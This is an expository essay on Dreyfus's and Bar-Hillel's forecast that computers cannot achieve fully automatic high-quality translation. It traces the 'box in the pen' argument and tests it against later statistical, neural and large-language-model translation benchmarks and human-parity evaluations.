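# Dreyfus's forecast about fully automatic high-quality machine translation

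## What Dreyfus forecast and why

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Research on it began around 1950, and within a few years many researchers expected machines to do the work of human translators, at least on scientific prose. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that digital computers would not be able to do this work. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, published the paper, which also covered chess, problem solving and pattern recognition. Dreyfus saw the clearest failure in translation. He took much of his argument from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem who had worked on machine translation and had come to believe that its most ambitious goal could not be achieved.

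### Early hopes and a standard of quality

When Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the full-time equivalent of 200 to 250 workers and cost about three million dollars that year. The early results help to explain this growth. In 1952 researchers worked by hand through programs that did little more than look up Russian words in a dictionary. Bar-Hillel recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that an English-speaking expert could usually make sense of the output with enough time and effort.

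A dictionary does not show which of a word's meanings the writer intended. The standard answer to this problem came from the American mathematician Warren Weaver, who sent a memorandum on machine translation to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. Weaver reasoned that if a reader could see an ambiguous word together with N words on either side, the word's meaning would no longer be in doubt once N was large enough. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right choice in a tolerable share of cases.

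Bar-Hillel thought this hope had led the field to pursue the wrong goal, which he called fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). He meant translation done without human help and as good as the work of "an average qualified translator". He accepted that such a translator makes mistakes and that a poor machine will avoid some of them, and said he was comparing averages only. Anyone who needed that level of quality would have to pay for post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output. He warned in particular against settling for a machine that always produced smooth sentences and got about 95% of them right, because readers would have few cues to tell which sentences were wrong.

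In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel admitted to having used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that serves one reader well may fail another, or fail the same reader in a different situation, which makes the forecast harder to score. Bar-Hillel was still no more hopeful about the original goal, which he said had led to a dead end.

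### "The box was in the pen"

Dreyfus borrowed an argument from an appendix to the 1960 survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into a language with separate words for the two has to choose one, and every competent reader chooses the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice.

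Readers work out which sense of "pen" is meant because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box is too large to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen, and people writing in ordinary circumstances describe things that can happen, so the writer almost certainly meant the playpen. Grammar isn't enough to choose between the senses, since both are nouns and either can follow "in the". The choice requires world knowledge, meaning knowledge of things and situations rather than of words and grammar, and no dictionary or translation program of 1960 contained it.

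Bar-Hillel used a second pair of sentences to show that neighbouring words don't always settle the meaning of "pen", even if "toy" points towards the playpen in his first example. A program that chooses the writing sense whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, although the neighbouring words are the same. He argued that Weaver's claim holds for intelligent readers because they bring to the N words a great deal that is not in those words, and that applying the claim to a computer was a fallacy.

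Bar-Hillel's colleagues tended to suggest at first that the machine be given the knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person would.

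That concession leaves the argument weaker than its title suggests. It gives good reason to think that a translator needs world knowledge and some way of drawing on the right piece of it. Nobody in 1960 knew how to supply either to a machine, as the paper correctly says, but the argument does not show that this could never be done.

Bar-Hillel's example also doesn't show that a machine would fall short of the standard. He did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to admit that a whole scientific article might contain none. He held that as long as they occurred sometimes, a translation service that claimed human quality would need a post-editor. But if the standard is the *average* output of a qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, a machine could mistranslate an occasional sentence of this kind and still meet the standard by doing better elsewhere.

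Bar-Hillel had a further reason to expect trouble, which does not depend on rare sentences. A Russian sentence of twenty words, with about two English renderings per word, has tens of thousands of possible combinations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations remain, and the work seems nearly done. Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion. He estimated that the methods of the day still left at least five or six words unsettled in an average sentence. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few percent to remain impossible.

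In the appendix to his survey, Bar-Hillel wrote that the barrier to fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) would last for "the foreseeable future". In the main text he went further, calling the appendix an almost complete demonstration that FAHQT was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Dreyfus quoted this stronger claim.

### Dreyfus's own reasons

By 1965 the record of machine translation looked poor. Five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on translation research in ten years, by the count Dreyfus cited. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard researcher who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation grim. But ten disappointing years do not prove much about the next fifty, so Dreyfus needed reasons to think the difficulty would last.

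Dreyfus began with the number of possible cues, adopting the pen argument and adding a point about search. He argued that even if the relevant facts were finite and a machine could store them all, neither a machine nor a person could go through the whole list each time a word was ambiguous. Since people do understand each other, they must be doing something other than searching. Dreyfus thought that most cues stay on what the psychologist William James called the fringes of consciousness. For example, a person who notices a clock only when it stops had been marginally aware of its ticking.

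Even if the cues were few enough to handle, a programmer would still have to state in strict rules what each cue implies about meaning, and Dreyfus denied that such rules exist. He followed the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that language can be precise without being governed by rules. Wittgenstein compared our use of words to children playing with a ball, who can play without following the rules of any definite game.

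People rely on the situation to understand an ambiguous phrase. Dreyfus's example was "stand near me", which can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The speaker doesn't specify a distance and the hearer doesn't need one, because their shared purpose narrows the meaning just enough to act on. Dreyfus called the ability to understand language in this way ambiguity tolerance. He thought that digital computers lacked it by definition, because they could deal only with discrete and unambiguous information.

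Dreyfus's last reason is that a word takes its meaning from its context, which is made up of other words whose meanings depend in part on that word. People manage because they leave everything slightly vague and make precise only what they need to. A programmer who has to make the context fully explicit must fix the meaning of every other word before fixing the meaning of any one word, which is circular.

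This is a serious objection to any program that fixes meanings one at a time and permanently, but it much less clearly applies to every program a digital computer could run. A machine can store a number for how likely each sense is and adjust all the numbers together as it reads. In the same paper, Dreyfus described a similar program, Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, which combined probabilities to recognize patterns. He objected that it still had to work from a specific list of traits. That objection concerns where the traits come from and does not show that a discrete machine is unable to represent doubt. The step from "digital" to "unable to tolerate ambiguity" is the one most open to challenge in the paper.

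Dreyfus summed up his forecast in a table that sorts intelligent activities into four areas. Word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary falls under simple association, where context does not matter and computers do well. Translating a natural language falls under non-formal activity, along with guessing riddles and recognising distorted patterns. Dreyfus called non-formal activity "totally intractable" for digital computers. The table lists suitable kinds of program for the other three areas, such as decision trees or search with rules of thumb, but the entry for non-formal activity is "None".

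### Conditions and tensions

Dreyfus was careful not to set a date. He made fun of the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. The most Dreyfus said about timing was that digital computers might be near their limit. Because his forecast has no deadline, the passage of time alone cannot refute it. One clear success would, but only if critics and defenders agree on what counts as a success and as the sort of machine he meant.

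Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. If the brain obeys the laws of physics, then equations describe what it does, and a computer with enough memory and time could solve them. But he considered this useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. The impossibility he had in mind therefore depended on what programmers could do and how much computing was practical, and was never strictly logical.

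Dreyfus wrote that because people do not pick up their grasp of facts and situations from explicit rules, the only way to make a computer translate is "to program it to learn about the world". Bar-Hillel had also said that machines would have to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", before they could consistently translate well, though he later dismissed speculation about such machines as premature at best. Yet two pages after his own remark, Dreyfus denied that appealing to learning solves the problem. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown" to a child who has no language yet, the child cannot tell whether the word names the colour, the shape, the size or the table itself. Following Wittgenstein, Dreyfus argued that the child learns because it already shares some of the teacher's goals and activities. A machine that shared none of them would have no way to begin learning.

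The two remarks are consistent if human involvement comes first and learning second. But his argument then depends on the claim that no other kind of learning would be enough. Dreyfus had very little to test that claim on in 1965, since the only language-learning program he thought worth discussing learned to pair nonsense syllables.

Dreyfus also endorsed a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that translation might need a new type of computer. Shannon imagined one whose individual parts do nothing simple or easy to describe, and which works naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". Dreyfus concluded that the long-term hope lay in non-digital machines, and that for now people should work with computers, for instance by using a mechanical dictionary. But Shannon's description concerns how a computer is organised, and does not rule out a digital machine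 running a program organised that way.

### How the forecast changed

Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) kept the argument and stated its conclusion more strongly. It treated a 1966 government report as the final judgment on the translation boom. Dreyfus wrote that machine translation even of typed scientific texts was "still over the horizon" and that the horizon was receding. The book also changed "stand near me" to "stay near me" and replaced the scientist at Los Alamos with an astronaut on the moon.

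Dreyfus also had to answer a new opponent on learning, Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT and one of his fiercest critics. Papert had argued that nobody should expect a machine to perform like an adult before someone has taught it, and that researchers should aim for a machine with a child's ability to learn. Dreyfus at first called this an evasion, for the reason he had given in 1965. Near the end of the book he was more guarded. He said that he had argued only against programming adult intelligence directly, and that it was beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time to determine whether a "child computer" could start from simple responses and work its way up to intelligence. He still saw no reason to expect that a machine without human needs and a human body could gain access to the human world. In his summary of what computers could not do, he wrote that human ways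 of being in a situation were unprogrammable "in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The words "in principle" make the limit sound permanent, but "presently conceivable techniques" seems to leave room for later methods.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book as an attempt to prove artificial intelligence impossible. Dreyfus protested in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974. He wrote that he had explicitly denied offering such a proof and had tried to explain a pattern of failures. He then made the pen example harder. Knowing the sizes of books and pens normally settles the meaning of "The book is in the pen", but in a James Bond film the book might well be inside a fountain pen. A list of facts about sizes is therefore not enough, because the situation determines which facts matter and what they mean. Williams apologised for having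 overlooked the denial, but doubted that Dreyfus had kept to it throughout the book. The doubt is fair, because a table with "None" in the space for programs seems to go beyond reporting past failures.

In the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) declared that the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules had reached a dead end, while repeating that nobody had proved it impossible. The technology had changed by then, and he welcomed neural networks, which are webs of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the inputs yield the desired outputs, so nobody has to write down the rules. His argument no longer targeted digital hardware as such. He accepted that researchers could simulate neural networks on digital computers, and said that a computer doing so did not count as the kind of symbol-processing machine he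 had attacked.

His doubts moved to how networks generalise to cases outside their training. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day. Dreyfus gave no source for the story, but his argument does not depend on it. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network will reliably find the one humans would make only if it shares their common sense. A designer can rule out the wrong generalisations in advance, but the network then depends on the designer's common sense, which will not carry over to new contexts. Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial wiring of a human brain. He expected the approach to get its "deserved chance to fail". For translation, the worry would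 be that a network translates "pen" correctly throughout its training texts and then gets it wrong in a new sentence.

### Four claims to keep apart

In these texts, Dreyfus defended several claims that can be true or false separately, and evidence about machine translation bears on each differently.

(a) From 1965 to 1992, Dreyfus consistently held that explicit rules and stored facts would not produce fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). A system that learns from examples and translates well does not refute this claim.

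(b) *No digital computer will produce FAHQT.* This is the forecast in the 1965 table. Dreyfus's concession about simulating the brain qualifies it, and by 1992 he no longer relied on it. Any digital system that meets Bar-Hillel's standard refutes it, however the system works.

(c) *Good translation needs context and world knowledge.* The pen example supports this claim best. The claim is about the task, so a machine that translates well may confirm it, if the machine turns out to use such knowledge.

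(d) *Only a being with human goals, involved in human situations, can have that grasp of context.* This is Dreyfus's main addition to Bar-Hillel's argument, and he uses it to infer (b) from (c). If (c) is true and a computer without such goals or involvement achieves FAHQT, then (d) is false.

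## Tests of whether machines resolve ambiguity from context

Bar-Hillel thought that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia before it could reliably translate sentences like "The box was in the pen". Nobody ever wrote such an encyclopedia, but later researchers built systems that learn likely translations from large collections of text. These systems often choose the right sense of a word without being given the size of a box or a pen.

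### How a system chooses a sense from text

The machine translation programs that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus knew were rule-based, meaning that people wrote their dictionaries and grammar rules. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the weakness of this method with the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." Grammatically, "duck" could be a bird or a movement. A rule-based program that handles one sentence at a time cannot use the football in the second sentence as a clue, so it may well choose the bird.

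Statistical machine translation replaces the rules with probabilities. To translate an English sentence e into German, the system chooses the German sentence g that maximises

P(g) × P(e|g)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability of g as a piece of German, which researchers estimate from German text. The second, the translation model, is the probability of the English sentence e given g, which they estimate from existing human translations. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of g given e equals P(g) × P(e|g) / P(e). Since P(e) is the same for every candidate, it does not affect which candidate is most probable.

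As an invented example for the pen, suppose the translation model gives 0.6 for "Stift" (a writing pen) and 0.2 for "Laufstall" (a playpen), and the language model makes the German sentence ten times as probable with "Laufstall" as with "Stift". The scores are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "Stift" and 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for "Laufstall", so the correct sense scores higher. If the language model favours "Laufstall" by only 2 to 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and the wrong sense scores higher. The break-even point is 3 to 1, because the translation model favours "Stift" by that ratio.

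A language model can give a higher probability to the playpen translation because people who write German mention things lying in playpens more often than things lying in writing pens. Word frequencies therefore reflect facts about size, even if no one records those facts, but sometimes only weakly. The usual language models of the time counted runs of only a few words, and most systems translated each sentence separately, so the toy box in Bar-Hillel's preceding sentence did not affect the translation.

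Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on pairs of source and translated sentences. Each word starts as a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the word occurs, and a procedure called attention adjusts the list to fit the sentence. The network uses numbers set during training to compute three more lists from each word's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "pen" with the key of every word in the sentence and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The new list for "pen" is the weighted average of all the values. If "box" had a weight of 0.5 and "in" a weight of 0.3 (again invented numbers), the new list would mostly carry information about boxes and containment, which would make the network more likely to choose a German word for an enclosure.

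Dreyfus objected that fixing the meanings of words one at a time is circular. A network with attention revises its representations of all the words together through many layers, so it does not need to settle any word's meaning first.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text in general, and it can translate on request. It usually uses attention too, but it has two advantages. It can take in a whole document, including the sentence about the toy box. It also learns from ordinary text in each language, which is far more plentiful than translated text. Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that neural translation systems benefit from knowledge already acquired in such general training.

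### Why the test sentences come in pairs

Translating the pen sentence correctly is, by itself, weak evidence that a system uses context. A system that always translated "pen" as "playpen" would pass, and an LLM's training text may have included Bar-Hillel's example along with the answer. A better test uses new sentences and puts the same ambiguous word in two contexts that require different translations.

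*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2020) tests whether networks resolve ambiguity when translating from Chinese into English. It has 600 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair share an ambiguous word or structure. In one pair, the same Chinese word means "attack" in a sentence about an army and a building, and "research" in a sentence about people who spend two years on a technical problem. Each sentence comes with a correct translation and a wrong one that uses the meaning from the other sentence. A network passes an item if it gives the correct translation a higher average probability per word.

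Someone who guesses will get 50% of such items right, but only 25% of pairs (½ × ½) when both answers must be right. A system that ignores context and always picks the same sense will also get 50% of the items right, but none of the pairs.

The better of the two networks that He and colleagues trained, a Transformer (the design that made attention standard), got 60.1% of the items right. It was right on both sentences or wrong on both in only 31% of pairs. In the other 69% it got one right and one wrong, which means it chose the same reading in both sentences despite the change of context. Those pairs account for 34.5 points of its accuracy, so it got both sentences right in about 26% of pairs, almost exactly what guessing would give. For single words, as opposed to ambiguous sentence structures, the same arithmetic gives only about 20%.

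These networks learned from nine million sentence pairs, and their accuracy was still rising when He and colleagues ran out of data. The researchers also gave the English translations alone to language models trained on general text. The best of them, BERT-large, picked the sensible translation 71.2% of the time without seeing the Chinese. The researchers warn against comparing this score directly with the translation scores, because the procedures differ. The result still suggests that much of the knowledge the translation networks lacked was available in ordinary English text.

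Researchers have since run LLMs on the same sentences. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, beat the company's GPT-4o on the ambiguous words, but that LLMs without such reasoning did better than those with it on the ambiguous structures. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the two kinds of model. Both studies used automatic measures of how closely a whole sentence matches a reference translation. These measures can give a good translation a lower score because it is worded differently, and they do not show how often the model chose the right sense, so neither result can be compared with the 26%.

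### Common and rare senses

Choosing between two ready-made translations is also easy to score but not very realistic, since a system might never produce either of them. In *DIBIMT*, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) had systems write their own translations of 667 English sentences into eight languages. Each sentence, such as "He poured a shot of whiskey", contains an ambiguous word and enough context to settle its meaning. For each language, annotators listed good and bad translations of the word. For "shot", the German "Gläschen" (a small glass) is good and "Injektion" (an injection) is bad. A program then looks for the listed words in the output.

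GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, 71.1%, ahead of the commercial translation services DeepL (65.7%) and Google Translate (56.9%). Older open systems mostly scored between 20% and 58%. These percentages exclude translations that match neither list, about a quarter of GPT-4's output. Its true score could therefore be anywhere from about 53%, if all of those were wrong, to about 78%, if all were right. When annotators checked unmatched translations by hand and extended the lists, average accuracy rose by almost 20 points, so many of those still unmatched are probably right.

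The test is deliberately hard. Its ambiguous words have more than ten senses on average, and only 11% of the sentences use a word in its most common sense. Across all the systems, accuracy averaged 35 points lower on senses ranked ninth or below in frequency than on the most common senses. In over three quarters of errors, the system chose a more common sense than the right one. Google Translate, for instance, translated "The pitcher delivered the ball" into Dutch with a verb for delivering goods. A system that scores low on this test may do far better on ordinary text, which uses words in their common senses more often.

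GPT-4 produced those translations in November 2023, and LLMs have improved a lot since. The clearest recent evidence comes from a related task in English. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the right sense of 4,861 ambiguous words in context from lists of dictionary senses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose correctly 95.6% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. Always picking the most frequent sense would score 61.6%, so these models were clearly using the context.

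Philippov and colleagues found that many of the apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items and changed the answer for 211 of them. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 91.8% against the key before this review and 95.6% against the corrected one. GPT-5.5 had helped to pick the items for review, which could have biased the key towards its own answers, but Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained almost as much. These gains are also some evidence against memorisation, since a model that had simply memorised the published key would have repeated its errors.

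Many of the remaining mistakes involve fine distinctions. For example, the dictionary separates "however" used for concession from "however" used for contrast, a distinction most translations would never need. When Philippov and colleagues merged such senses, the best models reached 98.7% accuracy, or about one error in 75 ambiguous words. The lexicographers often disagreed about the fine senses on the items they reviewed. Dreyfus might have expected this, since he held that people narrow a meaning only as far as the situation requires.

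The task is still easier than translation, because the model is given the possible senses and doesn't have to find a word in another language. Rare senses may also remain a weak point. Roberto Navigli, one of the makers of DiBiMT, argued in 2026 that LLMs persistently fail on them, according to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026).

### Context beyond the sentence

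In Bar-Hillel's example, the reader learns from an earlier sentence that the box is a toy box. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tests whether LLMs use earlier sentences when they translate from English into French. In one item, the first sentence mentions a river and the second is "It feels great to finally see it." French has two words for "river", the feminine "rivière" and the masculine "fleuve", and the last "it" must agree with the one already used. The model is given the French version of the first sentence and chooses between two French versions of the second. A matching item uses the other word for "river", so the right answer switches.

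When Ataee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it got 97% of the pronouns right on the half of the items they had kept for final testing. On a second set of items, where the model had to repeat the French word already used for something like "attack", it got 96%. The system that the test's makers built in 2018 had scored 72% and 57%. These scores count single items, but getting 97% of items right means getting both items right in at least 94% of matched pairs, which a model that ignored the first sentence could not do.

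Each half has only 100 items of each type, and GPT-4o got just 88% on pronouns in the half that the researchers used to develop their prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The items also demand little world knowledge. They test grammar, such as agreement with "rivière", and consistency, such as repeating the word for "attack". The result shows that LLMs can carry information from one sentence to the next, which the older systems could not do, but it does not settle whether they can work out an unusual situation.

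A newer experiment comes closer to that question by giving 150 familiar nouns new meanings. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) told nine LLMs, for example, that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple", then asked them to translate sentences into English. Some sentences suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness, and others suited the old one, such as one about employment. The models used the new meaning 86% of the time when the sentence supported it and 64% of the time when the sentence supported the old one.

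The models could not have learned from any collection of text that a programmer is an apple, so they must have taken the new meaning from the prompt. They also responded to how firmly the prompt stated it. When Wu and colleagues changed "means" to "may mean", the gap between the two kinds of sentence widened from 22 to 36 percentage points, as one would expect with a careful reader. But seven of the nine models used the invented meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it, which a human translator would rarely do. Overall use of the new meaning ranged from 25% for a small 2024 model to 98% for a larger one from 2025.

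Dreyfus's idea of ambiguity tolerance suggests another kind of test, in which the translator should preserve an ambiguity. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) includes a well-known Latin sentence that promises a soldier's safe return or foretells his death, depending on where the reader pauses. Most models translated it into German as a plain promise of safe return. A human translator would also find it difficult to preserve the ambiguity, because German normally needs a comma that fixes the meaning. Because the benchmark selects examples that strong models fail on, it shows that such failures still occur but not how often.

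### Correct output and understanding

Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of LLMs in translation calls Dreyfus's critique into question "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", that is, judging only by what the system produces. They also argue against Dreyfus using Wittgenstein, one of his own authorities. In their view, statistical systems and LLMs come closer to Wittgenstein's view of meaning than a dictionary program could, because they learn from how people use words and do without strict rules. They base their case on the history of the field and worked examples like the duck, and report no experiment of their own. They concede that current methods offer no plausible model of how a person understands a problem.

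A defender of Dreyfus can reply that a system may produce the right word from word statistics without understanding, and there is good evidence that some systems have worked this way. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) studied "attractors", words that often occur alongside one sense of an ambiguous word. They measured how strongly each attractor is associated with each sense, and used the results to find and build sentences that systems were likely to mistranslate. A system that depends on attractors will do well on ordinary sentences but badly when the situation makes an unlikely reading correct, as in Dreyfus's James Bond version of the pen example.

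A correct choice does not show which cue the system used. He and colleagues noticed that many of their sentences could be solved from familiar combinations such as "leg" and "table", without reasoning about furniture. When a system gets both halves of a pair right, the context must have changed its output in the right way, so a fixed preference for one sense cannot explain the result. Attractors still could, unless the test makers also matched the surrounding words, as Bar-Hillel did with the pen and the inkstand. Getting both halves right also does not show that the system has goals or any involvement in the situation, which Dreyfus thought a grasp of context required.

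But Dreyfus's forecast covered output as well as process. His 1965 table placed translation beyond digital computers, and Bar-Hillel defined fully automatic high-quality translation by the quality of the result. A machine that reliably met that standard would refute claim (b), that no digital computer can meet it, even if the machine understood nothing. Whether it understood would still matter for claim (d), that only a being with human goals can grasp context. If the machine translated well without grasping context, (d) could still be true, but good translation would not require that grasp.

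The objection about word statistics also depends on what "word statistics" means. If it means counts of which words occur near each other, the objection predicts that models will fail when a prompt gives a word a meaning that no text has ever given it, but the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested usually adopted such meanings. If it means any pattern a network can learn from text, including how to apply a new definition, the objection no longer predicts any particular mistake, and no test of translations could show whether a machine was using word statistics or understanding.

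## Comparisons of machine output with human translation

The standard for fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) applies to the whole translation, not only to the choice of word senses. Bar-Hillel proposed a way to test for this when he discussed a group at Georgetown University that claimed to translate Russian chemistry texts fully automatically. At a demonstration, the group had mostly used texts it had already prepared for the machine. Bar-Hillel wanted an outside body to choose a large and varied set of texts from the field, and the machine's translations to be carefully compared with a qualified translator's.

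Nobody had tested the group's claims in this way when Dreyfus wrote. Researchers have since compared machines with human translators many times, and the results have depended heavily on who chose the texts, who translated them and how the raters compared the translations.

### Statistical systems and Google's neural system

Google Translate used a statistical system until 2016, when Google began to replace it with a neural one. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) compared both systems with human translators. They took 500 sentences for each language pair from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages rated the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (meaning fully preserved and grammar correct).

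| Languages | Statistical | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The statistical system scored between 0.36 and 0.95 points below the human translators, with the largest gaps in the two Chinese pairs. From Chinese to English, the human translators scored 4.64 and the statistical system 3.69. The neural system scored 4.26, which closed 60% of the gap. From English to Spanish, it closed almost 90%. The Google researchers reported that the new system cut translation errors by 60% on average, but that figure seems to be based on ratings like these rather than a count of mistakes.

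Google chose the sentences itself, though at random. The raters saw each one in isolation, which makes the test easier than Bar-Hillel's. A rater who sees only "The box was in the pen" doesn't know that the box holds toys, so has no reason to mark a machine down for translating "pen" as the writing instrument.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticised the new system in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an article in The Atlantic in January 2018. One of his test passages describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". Google's French version was "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast because a French possessive agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. A competent translator would notice this and add a word or two to restore the contrast. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it, though he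 saw no reason in principle why a machine could never translate well.

Hofstadter's examples show that the system made mistakes a good translator would not make, but not how often, because he picked the passages and judged the results himself. Having an outside body choose the texts prevents both critics and developers from picking passages that favor their side.

### The dispute over human parity

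In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that they had reached human parity, meaning that raters in their test did not score the machine below human translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used news sentences from the 2017 competition at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Bilingual crowd workers compared each English translation with the Chinese sentence and scored it from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and the professional translators both averaged about 69.

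An outside body had chosen the texts for Microsoft's test, but the raters were not translators and saw one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's translations with human ones, showing them either single sentences or whole documents. When the translators judged how well single sentences preserved the meaning, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they judged whole documents for meaning, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. They preferred the English of the human translations in both conditions.

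Readers can notice some mistakes only by comparing sentences. In one article, the machine gave the same phone app three different names, each of which might look acceptable on its own.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem in the source texts. Part of the "Chinese" test set was English news translated into Chinese, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. When they kept only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. The results of a later German-English experiment, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), are consistent with this, as crowd workers tended to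 favour literal machine translations and mark down freer human ones.

Microsoft showed that crowd workers could not tell its system's translations from professional ones when they judged one sentence at a time. This is a much weaker finding than equal quality on whole articles.

### The WMT results of 2025

WMT has since adopted most of these corrections, and its competition now comes closest to the test Bar-Hillel wanted. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers collected news, social media threads, speech from online videos and fiction, all originally in the source language. Translation agencies supplied human translations, known as references. Raters saw each passage within its document, marked every error as minor or major, and scored the passage from 0 to 100. Some organisers work for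 Google and Cohere, whose models took part, so the group is only partly independent, though its members come from nearly twenty institutions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, ranking first or tying for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. The table covers the 13 pairs that had both a human translation and scores out of 100. Each pair had different raters, so scores are comparable only within a row.

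| Languages | Human | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | paid bilingual crowd |
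| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | paid bilingual crowd |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | university linguists and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | university linguists and students |
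| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | university linguists and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | paid bilingual crowd |

For two more language pairs, professional translators marked errors, and a formula converted these into a score. The human translation beat every machine in Japanese-to-Chinese translation and tied with the two best machines in English-to-Korean. Across all 15 pairs, the human translation won or tied for first place in six. In the other nine, at least one machine beat it by a statistically significant margin.

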